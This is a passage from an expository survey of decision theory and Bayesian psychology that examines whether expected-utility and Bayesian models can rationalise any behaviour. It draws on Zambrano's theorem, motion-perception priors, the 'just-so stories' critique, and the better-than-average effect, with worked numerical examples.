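Several economists have looked for extra evidence that would separate belief from need. A person who can make a loss less likely, for instance by clearing her gutters, reveals something about how bad the loss would be, but this is generally not enough to separate the two. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) tried to determine both probability and utility without restricting how preferences in one state relate to preferences in another. A 2016 note with the same title generalizes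 their main result. It assumes that the person also has preferences over lotteries in which the state is part of the prize, and that these agree with her ordinary preferences within each state.

If a machine made it rain or stay dry with equal chances, someone who valued money equally in both would pay up to 0.50 for a ticket on rain, but the ice-cream seller would pay up to 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. An observer could infer from this that money is worth 3.5 times as much to her in the rain, and then work back from the price of 0.6 to her belief of 0.3. But nobody can offer her such a machine, so the observer has to ask her what she would pay instead of watching what she does.

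The inferred probability also depends on which extra evidence is used. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two sets of axioms for preferences that vary with the state. One set, by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, uses an auxiliary probability that the theorist chooses arbitrarily, so the resulting probability is not unique. The other set, by Karni and Schmeidler, gives a unique probability, but it can differ from the one a classic theorem would assign, even when the person's preferences look the same in every state.

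### Actions that no belief can justify

If the observer knows the utilities and only the beliefs are free, expected utility rules out the actions that are not best under any belief. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved that these are exactly the actions that some mixture of other actions strictly dominates. Choosing the umbrella frame with no cloth is one of them. Pearce was studying games, where the state is what the other players do. Battigalli (2025), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, notes that statisticians already had other versions of the result and calls it the Wald–Pearce lemma.

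Cheng and Börgers (2023) illustrate the lemma in *Dominance and Optimality* with numbers that we can apply to the weather. A person can choose a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry and 0 otherwise, or a safe payment. If the safe payment is worth 0.4, no belief about the weather makes it the best choice. Tossing a coin to choose between the tickets has an expected value of 0.5 whether or not it rains, so it strictly dominates the safe payment, as in Demski's example of the two risky acts. If the safe payment is worth 0.7, it is the best choice for anyone whose probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7.

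Pearce's proof uses a game against an opponent, unlike the geometric proof of Wald's theorem. Suppose an action is not best under any belief. An opponent picks the state, and the person's score is her payoff minus what the original action would have paid in that state. Whatever odds the opponent sets on the states, some other action gives her a positive average score. By the theory of such games, a single mixture of actions then gives her a positive average score in every state, so it strictly dominates the original action. In the example with the payment of 0.4, the opponent does best by making rain and dry weather equally likely, and her coin toss between the tickets guarantees her an average score of 0.1.

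A second lemma of Pearce's covers beliefs that give every state positive probability. In a finite problem, an action is best under some such belief exactly when it is admissible, with mixtures counted among the alternatives. Cheng and Börgers apply this to statistics, where it confirms Demski's original claim about non-dogmatic priors when there are finitely many states, acts and observations. They remark that statisticians do not seem to have noticed the result.

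In games, an observer can restrict a player's possible beliefs further by assuming that the player expects the others to act sensibly. Suppose the tickets pay according to whether a shop opens tomorrow, and the owner is better off opening whatever her customers do. A customer who takes the safe payment of 0.7 must think there is at least a 30 per cent chance that the owner will mistakenly keep the shop closed. If the observer assumes that the customer expects the owner to act sensibly, then the customer must expect the shop to open, and her only reasonable choice is the ticket that pays if it opens. Pearce called the choices that survive this kind of reasoning *rationalizable*. This requirement excludes more choices than dominance alone does.

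### Knowing only how people rank outcomes

Pearce's condition requires knowing *how much* a person prefers one outcome to another, but an observer often knows only the order of her preferences. In the ticket example, he may know that she prefers a winning ticket to the safe payment, and the safe payment to a losing ticket. This ranking is the same whether the safe payment has a utility of 0.4 or 0.7. He can therefore always explain her taking the safe payment by assuming that its utility is 0.7 and that she thinks both weather outcomes are equally likely.

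Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, worked out what expected utility still excludes in this case. Mixtures no longer matter, and if no two outcomes tie, the theory excludes an action only if some other single action is better in every state, as *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) explains. Where outcomes tie, the theory excludes an action only if, for every set of states that the person might regard as the only possible ones, some other single action is at least as good throughout the set and better somewhere in it. The theory does not exclude the choice of the woman who leaves her umbrella and wears suede shoes, because nothing is better than suede if she considers only dry weather possible.

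John Ledyard had reached a similar conclusion for players whose beliefs the observer is not free to choose. *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium* (1986) starts from a game in which each player has a prior that gives every possibility positive weight. A *Bayes equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that each is best given that player's prior and the others' strategies. Ledyard showed that any undominated strategies form such an equilibrium once we stretch or compress each player's utilities without changing their order, and he concluded that the theory can explain "almost anything" players do.

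In the ticket example with an even prior, choosing a safe payment worth 0.4 is a mistake, since either ticket is worth 0.5. Raising the payment's utility to 0.7 makes it the right choice with the same prior. Fixing the prior therefore rules out little if utilities can be chosen freely. Ledyard thought that assumptions about utilities, priors and equilibrium have meaningful implications only in combination. He did not conclude that the equilibrium hypothesis is empty.

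### Two purchases under one belief

An observer who doesn't know the utilities can still learn something by comparing choices. *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* (Zambrano, 2005) surveys earlier results of this kind. Zambrano credits Larry Epstein with pointing out in 2000 that refuting expected utility requires choices from at least two different sets of options, made under the same belief. Lo showed the same year that a single choice from a finite set can't distinguish expected utility from a much wider class of theories that share only one of Savage's axioms, which says roughly that better outcomes make an act better.

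In *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2015) later found a complete test for people who are averse to risk. Suppose a shop sells tickets that pay 1 if it rains on Saturday and others that pay 1 if it stays dry. On Monday the rain tickets cost 0.6 and the dry tickets 0.4, and a customer buys ten rain tickets and eight dry ones. Someone averse to risk prefers similar payouts in both kinds of weather, so she buys more of the expensive ticket only if she thinks rain is at least 60 per cent likely.

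On Tuesday the prices are swapped and the customer has less to spend. She buys two rain tickets and three dry ones. By the same reasoning, she must now think dry weather is at least 60 per cent likely. No single prior can explain both purchases, though a different prior can explain each one.

In this simplest case, with two states and two purchases, Echenique and Saito show that two inequalities between prices express everything the theory implies. With more purchases, they use longer chains of comparisons, chosen so that the unknown probabilities cancel out. They also show that a computer can check the full condition efficiently.

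The customer's two purchases become possible if the value of money can vary with the weather in any way. Money could be much more useful to her in the rain when she has many tickets, and less useful when she has few. Making money always 3.5 times as useful in the rain would not be enough, because that has the same effect on her purchases as a different prior.

Even the freer version excludes some behaviour. Suppose the customer buys six rain tickets and four dry ones on Monday, then four rain tickets and six dry ones on Tuesday. She spends 5.2 each day, but each day she could have bought the other day's combination for 4.8 and had 0.4 left for more tickets. Her purchases are inconsistent whatever she believes about Saturday's weather.

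### Zambrano's theorem

Zambrano's own theorem concerns an observer who knows nothing about a person's utilities or beliefs but sees a sequence of actions and of conditions in the world, such as whether a woman carries her umbrella each day and whether it rains. Zambrano proved that any such sequence of actions is consistent with maximizing expected utility and updating by Bayes' rule.

1. Match each action with a different condition of the world. In his example, carrying the umbrella goes with rain and leaving it at home goes with sun. The match can be arbitrary, but there must be at least as many conditions as actions.

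2. Give the woman a utility of 1 when her action matches the weather, and 0 when it doesn't.

3. Look up what she did each day, and attribute to her a forecast that makes it best. If she carried the umbrella, her probability of rain that day was 3/4. If she left it at home, it was 1/4.

4. Combine the forecasts into one prior. Each state is now a complete history of the weather, for ever. Her prior treats the days as independent, with a chance of rain on each day equal to that day's forecast.

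For example, five days might go like this:

| Day | Weather | What she does | Her attributed probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sun | Carries umbrella | 0.75 |
| 2 | Sun | Carries umbrella | 0.75 |
| 3 | Rain | Leaves it at home | 0.25 |
| 4 | Sun | Carries umbrella | 0.75 |
| 5 | Rain | Leaves it at home | 0.25 |

She is wrong every day, but this is consistent with her prior, which assigns a probability of about 0.001 to five wrong forecasts in a row. She updates correctly on what she has seen but learns nothing about tomorrow, because the days are independent under her prior. In effect, the observer chooses her prior chance of rain for each day after seeing what she does.

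The theorem also holds if she cares about the future. Nothing she does changes the weather or her forecasts, so her best plan is to take the best action for each day.

The construction lets the observer choose the utility function as well as the beliefs. Zambrano requires that at least two actions differ in utility in some condition, which excludes an agent who is indifferent whatever happens. But strict dominance no longer rules anything out. If the woman sometimes carries the umbrella frame with no cloth, the observer can add a third condition, such as fog, and suppose that carrying the frame in fog is worth 1 to her. The theorem therefore doesn't show that beliefs alone can explain everything. Zambrano notes that earlier work by Blume and Easley and by Nyarko found that, when the utilities are known, Bayesian learning can produce any pattern of *undominated* actions over time, so dominated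 actions are still ruled out.

### Adding what the observer knows

Zambrano then asks whether the result still holds if the observer knows more about the woman's beliefs. Suppose he knows her *parameter space*, the set of possibilities over which she has a prior. The result still holds if that set contains every possible weather history, because the construction above uses exactly that set. To rule out some behaviour, the observer would also have to know something about her prior.

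One natural restriction is *exchangeability*. Someone treats a sequence as exchangeable if she thinks the order doesn't matter, so that rain, rain, sun is as likely as sun, rain, rain. Bruno de Finetti proved that she then reasons as though each day's weather were decided by flipping a coin with a fixed bias, which she may not know. As she watches the weather, her estimate of the chance of rain should settle towards a single number. The private calendar is not exchangeable, because it makes rain more likely on particular days.

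This still excludes no sequence of actions. The observer can suppose that she is already certain of the coin's bias, and choose utilities that make her indifferent between her actions given that belief. If she is sure the chance of rain is 0.3 every day, Zambrano's formula (with a misprint corrected) gives carrying the umbrella a utility of 1 in rain and 0.3 in sun, and leaving it at home 0.3 in rain and 0.6 in sun. Both actions then have an expected utility of 0.51 every day, so whatever she does is optimal.

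This explanation is hardly better than saying that she doesn't care about anything, which Zambrano's definition was supposed to exclude. It is also fragile, because if she were really indifferent, a small payment would be enough to make her carry the umbrella every day or leave it at home every day. An observer who could vary the payments would quickly find out whether she was indifferent.

The result fails when the observer knows that the woman treats the weather as exchangeable and that her prior is spread over all the possible frequencies of rain. She must then learn from the weather. If it rains on 30 per cent of days in the long run, her probability of rain approaches 0.3, which the observer can calculate from the weather record. With a fixed utility function, one of the two actions is better at 0.3 unless she is indifferent there, so she should eventually settle on that action. If she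 alternates for ever, the observer could choose utilities that make her indifferent at 0.3. But the same alternation in a town where it rained on 40 per cent of days would require different utilities, and her utilities can't depend on a frequency she has yet to discover.

If the observer also knows her exact prior, he doesn't have to wait as long. Suppose she starts out thinking every frequency of rain is equally likely. After *r* rainy days out of *n*, her probability of rain on the next day is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 0.4 after one rainy day in three, 0.5 after two in four, and 0.6 after five in eight. Suppose she carries the umbrella at 0.4, leaves it at home at 0.5, and carries it again at 0.6. The advantage of carrying it rises or falls in a straight line with the probability of rain, so it can't be positive, then negative, then positive again. The only utility function that explains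 all three choices is one on which carrying the umbrella makes no difference to her whether or not it rains.

Even when a person's beliefs are known and correct, expected utility can allow a wide range of behaviour if utilities may vary with the state. Zambrano describes a result by Green and Park (1996) in which the observer knows that the person's prior is correct. To be explained, a plan of action only has to ignore irrelevant information, a condition Zambrano calls very weak. The prior over frequencies restricts the umbrella carrier as much as it does because her utilities have to stay fixed while her beliefs change.

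### An extreme benchmark

Zambrano calls his theorem a "useful albeit extreme benchmark" and does not present it as a reason to abandon expected utility. He says that many researchers already knew the idea behind it, but he wanted to state it clearly because economists often argue for replacing expected utility on the grounds that people don't behave as it predicts. Expected utility by itself predicts nothing about a sequence of actions. Those economists have found a conflict between people's behaviour and expected utility combined with some assumption about what people want or believe, and the assumption might be at fault. Zambrano compares this to a principle familiar to philosophers of science, that evidence never contradicts the core of a theory in isolation.

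In practice, researchers make the theory testable by adding assumptions and defending them separately. The set of states is one of these assumptions, since nobody can observe how a person divides up the possibilities. Grabiszewski (2016), in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, therefore recommends that whenever a test rejects expected utility, researchers look for a different set of states that would make the same behaviour optimal. The customer who bought more rain tickets than dry ones on Monday and fewer on Tuesday failed the test when the only states were rain and dry weather. She could pass if the states also included whether the shop will honour the tickets, and she thought it would probably refuse to pay out on the rain tickets it sold on Tuesday.

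## Errors of perception and reasoning explained by priors, from 2002

Psychologists who study perception can control the evidence people receive, whereas economists who infer beliefs from choices rarely know what evidence the chooser had. The psychologists show someone a moving pattern, vary its speed and contrast, and ask how fast it seems to be going. People make consistent mistakes in these experiments, and many psychologists now explain the mistakes as the result of correct inference from noisy evidence and a prior.

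Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, gave a well-known explanation of why faint stripes seem to drift more slowly than bold stripes moving at the same speed. This illusion may be why drivers speed up in fog. They assumed that visual measurements of motion are noisy and that people expect slow motions more than fast ones. A faint pattern gives people poorer evidence about its speed, so their expectation of slowness has more influence on the speed they perceive.

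### A slow prior and a noisy measurement

Suppose something moves along a line, so the state is a single velocity *v*, negative for motion to the left. The prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance *p*. The visual system's measurement *m* is the true velocity plus normally distributed noise with variance *s*. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the product of two bell curves, exp(−*v*²/2*p*) for the prior and exp(−(*m* − *v*)²/2*s*) for the measurement. The product is largest where *v*/*p* = (*m* − *v*)/*s*, so the best estimate is *m* × *p*/(*p* + *s*).

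If the prior variance is 16 and the measurement is 6 degrees of visual angle per second, the estimate moves towards zero as the noise grows:

| Contrast | Noise variance | Weight on the measurement | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| Low | 16 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Very low | 48 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

How well this method estimates speed depends on how fast things really move. If true velocities have a variance of 16, as the prior implies, then halving every low-contrast measurement gives an average squared error of 8, compared with 16 for taking the measurements at face value. If true velocities have a variance of 64, the person experiences the same illusion, but halving gives an average squared error of 20, and she would do better without the prior.

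The same prior can change the direction in which something seems to move. When we watch a straight edge through a small window, we can see only its motion perpendicular to itself, because sliding it along its length changes nothing in view. Many velocities fit what we see, and the slowest is the perpendicular one. Only one velocity fits two edges with different tilts, but if the edges are faint and nearly parallel, they give only weak evidence for it.

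Weiss and colleagues demonstrated this with a rhombus moving horizontally. A thin rhombus seems to move horizontally at high contrast and diagonally at low contrast, while a fat one seems to move horizontally at both. A simplified version of their calculation that uses only the edges gives the same pattern. If the perpendiculars to the thin rhombus's sides point 35 and 55 degrees away from its true direction of motion, and the noise variance is a hundredth of the prior variance in suitable units, the estimated direction is wrong by about 4 degrees. Cutting the contrast to a tenth has the same effect as multiplying the noise variance by a hundred, and the error grows to about 40 degrees. For a fat rhombus whose perpendiculars point 5 and 85 degrees away, the error at the lower contrast is only about 5 degrees.

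Weiss and colleagues also showed three people a range of faint rhombuses, from thin to fat, and asked them to indicate the direction of motion with a computer mouse. The answers closely followed the model's predictions. The shape of the prior and the form of the noise were fixed, so the only free number was the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior, which they set by hand for each experiment. The model does exclude some behaviour, because no value of this ratio would make it predict that people judge thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones, or faint ones more accurately than bold ones. They acknowledged having no direct evidence for either the prior or the noise model.

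Since the estimate depends only on this ratio, someone with a strong expectation of slowness and precise measurements makes the same average error as someone with a weak expectation and noisy measurements. The second person's answers vary more from trial to trial, however. In our example, the estimates have a standard deviation of 2 when the prior and noise variances are both 16, and 1 when both are 4. Stocker and Simoncelli (2005), in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, therefore built a refined model that also had to account for this variation. They recovered a prior that favours slow speeds but gives more weight to fast ones than a normal distribution would.

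### The charge of telling just-so stories

By 2011 psychologists had built Bayesian models of memory, language, reasoning and much else. Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticized what they called Bayesian fundamentalism, the attempt to explain behaviour by studying the environment and the task while largely ignoring how the mind works. They also thought many Bayesian models merely repeated existing theories of mental mechanisms.

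Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, objected that modellers had too much freedom to change the prior, the utility function, or the *likelihood* (the probability of the evidence in each state) after seeing the data. The title compares such models to just-so stories, which explain a fact by a purpose invented to fit it. Bowers and Davis thought that if the data had come out differently, modellers would have built another Bayesian theory and again concluded that people were nearly optimal.

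The slow-motion prior was one of their main examples. They said it had no support independent of the illusions it explains, and that an optimal observer would surely expect different speeds from an oncoming car and a leaf in the wind. Experiments published in 2006 and 2007 also found that fast patterns can look faster at low contrast, the opposite of what a slow prior implies. Stocker and Simoncelli had remarked that if their own data showed this, they could fit it with a prior that rises again at high speeds, but they gave no reason to believe in such a prior other than that fit.

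Bowers and Davis also complained that Weiss and colleagues had added a function relating the contrast on the screen to the contrast people perceive only because it improved the fit. This is partly unfair, because although Weiss and colleagues did search for a function that fitted the speed data, they also cited another group that had measured the function separately for each person by asking which of two patterns had more contrast. When that group put the measured functions into the model, the model's predictions broadly agreed with the speed judgements.

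Other examples involve the utility function. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet nearly all jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie suggested in 2009 that a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal if he stood still, so jumping early may be optimal if his feelings are counted as well as goals. Bowers and Davis found this reasonable. But if goalkeepers had waited, a modeller could have called waiting optimal by counting only goals.

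### Choosing the model after the data

In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) examined how much the fit of some prominent models depended on choices that the modellers could have made differently. In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had asked people to predict quantities from partial information, such as the length of a poem given that a friend's favourite line is its fifth. For the poem question, they based their model's prior on the lengths of poems in an online collection. They concluded that people's answers were indistinguishable from optimal predictions.

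The model also assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem. Marcus and Davis found that most passages in a collection of favourites came from the beginning or end, with last lines about twice as common as first lines. Suppose poems have either 5 or 20 lines, equally often. On the original assumption, the fifth line is the favourite with probability 1/5 in a short poem and 1/20 in a long one, so if someone's favourite is the fifth line, the posterior probability that the poem is short is 0.8. If the last line is the favourite half the time, and the fifth line of a long poem only 1 per cent of the time, the posterior is 0.98. Only the signal process has changed, not the prior over lengths. Using the data on real favourites gave very different predictions from the published ones.

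Their second example concerned the *decision rule*, which turns a posterior into an answer. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman studied how a listener works out which object a speaker means. If the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, a speaker who means the blue circle could say "blue", which fits two objects, or "circle", which fits one. Frank and Goodman assumed that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are, so this speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, since "square" also fits two objects.

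With an even prior over the objects, a listener who hears "blue" should give the blue square a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.33), or 60 per cent. Frank and Goodman instead measured people's prior in a separate question. With that prior, their model gave the blue square 43 per cent and the blue circle 57 per cent, close to what people answered. Under standard decision theory, the speaker would always use the best word, so a speaker who meant the circle would never say "blue", and the listener should be certain of the blue square. A model with that assumption fits far worse, though Marcus and Davis considered it easier to justify in advance.

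Modellers can also make an error look rational by assuming that people answered a different question. People say that the run of coin tosses THTHTHHT is more likely than TTTTTTTT, although a fair coin gives both with the same probability. Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggested that people are instead judging which run better supports the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Marcus and Davis replied that people would still be making an error, in understanding the question rather than in reasoning. They thought such explanations should be rare and need independent support, because an answer that can be rationalized is not necessarily rational.

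### Frameworks, models and one failed prediction

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied to Bowers and Davis that no one can say what behaviour is optimal without specifying the problem, including what the person assumes. A Bayesian model is therefore a hypothesis about which problem people are solving, and it can make new predictions that fail. The general Bayesian approach is a framework for building such models, and no single experiment can refute it directly, just as none could refute the germ theory of disease. Scientists judge a framework by whether it keeps producing models that predict something new or only ones that need patching.

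Griffiths and colleagues agreed that Bayesian models have many adjustable parts, but noted that neural networks and other models of the mind do too. Bayesian modellers have to state their priors and utilities, which makes the adjustments easier to see. They also denied that modellers usually believe people carry out Bayesian calculations. A theory of aerodynamics helps explain how birds fly without describing their muscles, and in their view a Bayesian model explains behaviour in a similar way.

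In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), Bowers and Davis said they had never claimed that Bayesian models have more freedom than others. They objected that a model's good fit gives little support for its particular prior, since another prior with another likelihood would probably fit as well. In the poem study, for example, people's answers fitted one set of assumptions, but this does not show that people held those assumptions.

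Goodman, Frank and colleagues replied to Marcus and Davis in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). Frank had given more detail about the word-choice model in a blog post, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)* (2014). He wrote that the model had no parameters fitted to the data, and that he and his colleagues had used the same decision rule in 2009 on a separate, large data set. His group and at least one other had also repeated the experiment with very similar results. He thought the remaining complaint was that the model had covered only one task.

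In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis accepted that this line of work had used one rule consistently. But they listed Bayesian models of other tasks, some of which take the most probable answer, some the median, and some an answer chosen at random in proportion to its probability. They found no principle for choosing between these rules. For one experiment on how infants reason about squeaky toys, they counted 43 hypotheses the infants might consider and over 7,500 models a theorist could equally well have used. Frank's evidence answers the suspicion that he adjusted his model to fit, but it doesn't provide a principle for choosing between the rules.

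Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum explained people's judgements about whether towers of blocks would fall by supposing that people know Newtonian physics but see the blocks' positions imprecisely. When Marcus and Davis applied the same physics and the same kind of noise to weights on a balance beam, the model predicted that people would always be right for a wide range of arrangements. In fact, children and many adults make systematic errors, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot. The model could fail this test because Marcus and Davis kept its assumptions fixed when they changed the task.

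### Comparing priors with the world

Another way to restrict a prior is to measure the environment. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a 2013 review, explains that this is hard for the slow-motion prior because the speeds that reach the retina depend on how people move their bodies, heads and eyes as well as on what they look at.

The orientation of lines is easier to measure. In 2011, Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli asked people to compare the orientations of two patterns, some clear and some uncertain. A prior shifts the estimates of two equally uncertain patterns in the same way, which hides the shift, but comparing a clear pattern with an uncertain one reveals it. People's judgements of uncertain patterns leaned strongly towards horizontal and vertical. The researchers worked out the prior that would produce these errors, then measured the orientations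 of edges in a collection of photographs. According to the review, the two distributions matched. They could have differed, because the researchers did not use the photographs to fit the judgements.

Researchers have since added evidence from the brain. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*, published in 2025, compares priors derived from photographs, people's judgements and neural responses. It infers the last two from how precisely people and their neurons distinguish nearby orientations, assuming that the brain devotes more resources to common orientations. All three priors favour horizontal and vertical, and the one from photographs does so for both natural and built scenes. The assumption also removes some of the modeller's freedom, because it ties the precision of the evidence to the prior. If the assumption is wrong, though, the precision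 of the neural responses doesn't reveal a prior.

People could acquire this prior very early. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, from 2026, cites recordings in which horizontal and vertical edges already dominate what infants see at three weeks old. It also describes experiments in which kittens raised among only horizontal or only vertical lines later behaved as if blind to the other orientation. The kittens' experience changed their vision, but being insensitive to some lines is not the same as believing they are rare.

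A prior learned from experience should also differ between parts of the visual field. When we walk forward, the scene at the edge of our vision moves outwards, often quickly. Zhang, Kwon and Tadin reasoned that people should therefore expect outward motion there. They found that stationary objects at the edge of vision seemed to drift outwards, and that objects moving inwards at up to 7 degrees per second could seem still. A single prior favouring slow motion across the whole visual field would not have predicted this.

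### Carrying a prior to another task

A prior that belongs to the person, and not just to the model of one experiment, should also affect her behaviour in other tasks. Weiss and colleagues suggested testing whether the people who most underestimate the speed of faint stripes also make the largest errors about the direction of certain faint patterns, as they should if the model's free parameter is a stable feature of each person.

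In *Experience Can Change the 'Light-from-Above' Prior* (2004), Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst tested whether a prior changed in one task also affects judgements in another. People usually assume that light comes from above, so they see a disc brighter at the top as a bump and one brighter at the bottom as a hollow. Participants touched shapes while looking at them, with the shading arranged as though the light came from a different direction. Afterwards they judged shapes by sight as if they now expected the light to come from nearer that direction. The change also appeared in a second task, where they judged how light or dark a surface was. An explanation based only on a change in how people label bumps and hollows would not predict the second result.

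Neil Houlsby and colleagues compared people's whole priors across tasks in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations* (2013). People judged which faces looked more familiar in one task and picked the odd one out in another. The researchers inferred each person's prior over faces separately from each task and found that the two largely agreed. A researcher who lets a person's prior change with every task can't test it this way.

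### Explaining patients by their priors

Computational psychiatry uses mathematical models of learning and choice to study mental illness. Some researchers in the field cite Wald's complete class theorem to support the claim that any behaviour is optimal under some prior, but the theorem covers only undominated decision rules. To rationalize other behaviour, the observer must also be free to choose either how the agent believes signals are generated or the agent's utility function. Choosing only the prior and the beliefs about signals still leaves out strictly dominated acts.

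*Observing the Observer* (2010), by Jean Daunizeau and colleagues, treats both a person's prior and her loss function as unknowns for the experimenter to infer. The two are harder to tell apart in *active inference*, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, because it represents preferences as prior beliefs about what one will experience. In the umbrella example from the start, the woman's utilities were −1 for carrying the umbrella, −3 for getting wet and 0 for staying dry without it. Raising *e* to each of these powers and dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.26, 0.04 and 0.70. In this theory, she prefers staying dry without the umbrella in the sense that she most expects it.

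If "some prior" can include a person's beliefs about her own actions, then choosing a prior also means choosing a utility function. An observer could then explain why she carries an umbrella frame with no cloth by saying that she expects to carry one. This makes it easy to show that any behaviour is optimal, but the explanation no longer depends on what she believes about the weather.

Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage in *Optimal Inference with Suboptimal Models* (2015). They argue that when a patient's behaviour seems irrational, researchers should look for the beliefs that would make it optimal. They illustrate this by simulating addictive choices in a game where a player can accept a low offer or wait for a higher one, at the risk of losing both. If researchers fit the same model to everyone, they can describe each patient by a few numbers and see which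 numbers differ from those of healthy people. The theorem guarantees at most that some description exists, so the comparison needs other evidence to support it.

Suppose a patient can accept a low offer of 2 or wait, which pays 5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Waiting is worth only 1 on average. One patient may wait because he believes the chance is 0.5, which makes waiting worth 2.5. Another may know the chance is 0.2 but value the larger prize at 12, which makes waiting worth 2.4. A researcher who fixes the utilities in advance will attribute both choices to the patients' beliefs. Correct information about the odds might help the first patient but not the second. The researcher can distinguish the two by making the odds known, for example by letting a five-sided spinner decide the outcome in full view.

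The slow-motion arithmetic raises a similar problem for theories of autism. An autistic person who is less affected by a visual expectation may have a weaker prior or more precise sensory evidence, and we can't tell which from her average error. Povilas Karvelis and colleagues used a fuller model of people's responses in a 2018 study of healthy volunteers, *Autistic Traits, but Not Schizotypy, Predict Increased Weighting of Sensory Information in Bayesian Visual Integration*. They found more precise sensory evidence in volunteers with more autistic traits, but did not find weaker priors.

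## Biased judgement redescribed as false belief about evidence, 2011–2022

Unlike participants in perception experiments, people who judge their own driving draw on years of experience that no researcher has recorded. Economists have asked which judgements could be correct inferences from such unrecorded evidence. The answer depends mainly on whether economists assume that people correctly understand how the evidence arises.

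### More than half above the median

Surveys often find that most people rank themselves as better than average on simple tasks and worse than average on difficult ones. Psychologists usually treat this as a sign of misplaced confidence. Benoît and Dubra argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that rational Bayesian updaters could give the same answers.

Suppose 100 people take up driving, and none knows at first how good they are. The better 50 never have an accident in their first year, and each of the other 50 has one with probability 0.4. After a year, about 20 people have had an accident and know that they belong to the worse half. The other 80 are the 50 better drivers and 30 worse drivers who were lucky, so each should assign a probability of 50/80, or 0.625, to being in the better half. If a researcher asks all 100 which half they think they are in, 80 will say the better half.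 These 80 have made no error of reasoning and have no false beliefs about driving or accidents.

A difficult task has the opposite effect. Suppose only the better half of a group can pass a test, and each of them passes with probability 0.4. Out of 100 people, 20 pass and know they are in the better half. The 80 who fail include 30 from the better half, so each person who fails assigns a probability of 0.375 to being in the better half, and 80 per cent of the group rate themselves below the median.

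There is a limit to this. Exactly half of the drivers are in the better half, so the probabilities that people give to being there must average 0.5, as they do in the example (0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0). Likewise, their probabilities of being in the top 20 per cent must average 0.2. If people place themselves in that group only when they think they are at least 50 per cent likely to belong there, at most 40 per cent can do so, because a larger share would push the average above 0.2. Benoît and Dubra's bound is thus twice the size of the group, so everybody can claim a place in the top half, but at most 60 per cent can claim one in the top 30 per cent.

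The most famous data come from the psychologist Ola Svenson, who asked American and Swedish students in 1981 to compare their driving with that of the others in their group. Among the Americans, 93 per cent rated themselves more skilful than the median driver, as did 69 per cent of the Swedes. Both figures are within the bound. But about four-fifths of the Americans asked about safety placed themselves among the safest 30 per cent, well above the 60 per cent the bound allows.

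The bound assumes that drivers know how accidents relate to skill. Suppose the drivers in the example wrongly believe that a bad driver has an accident in the first year with probability 0.9. They then treat a clean record as much stronger evidence of skill than it is, and each of the 80 with clean records assigns probability 50/55, or 0.91, to being in the better half. The group's average is now 0.73, which is higher than true beliefs would allow, although everyone has used Bayes' rule correctly. Svenson's Americans may therefore have been biased about their own safety, or they may have reasoned well from a false belief about what a clean record shows, and we cannot tell which from their ratings.

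Money can make such ratings more precise. We might let someone choose whether to win a prize by scoring in the top 30 per cent on a quiz or by a coin landing heads. If she cares only about the prize, she should choose the quiz only if she thinks she has at least a 50 per cent chance of scoring that high. No more than 60 per cent of a rational, well-informed group should therefore choose the quiz.

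Experiments that test for overconfidence while taking the Bayesian argument into account have had mixed results. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, could not reject the hypothesis that their participants were rational and appropriately confident. In a working paper with the same title, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) reported two further experiments on easy quizzes and found that people placed themselves too high. They concluded that no rational population "with a good understanding of the nature of the quizzes" could have produced the data. In the version published in 2015, they instead concluded that no rational population of people who care only about money could have done so.

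Each of these conditions rules out a different explanation. Participants who misjudged how easy the quiz was for everyone else could have updated correctly and still placed themselves too high. Participants who enjoy backing themselves could have bet on their own scores without expecting to win. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the claim that people are rational and have true beliefs and simple preferences, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that people are rational.

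### Beliefs that average out

The limit on self-ratings reflects a general property of Bayesian updating. The woman with the barometer gave rain a probability of 0.3 before looking. She thought the barometer would fall with probability 0.38, which would raise her probability of rain to about 0.63, and stay steady with probability 0.62, which would lower it to about 0.10. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.3, the same as her prior. If she expected looking to make her more confident of rain on average, she should already have been more confident.

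A Bayesian's expected posterior always equals her prior, so her beliefs over time form what mathematicians call a *martingale*. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, notes that, conversely, if a sequence of beliefs is a martingale under some set of probabilities, a Bayesian with those probabilities could have held it.

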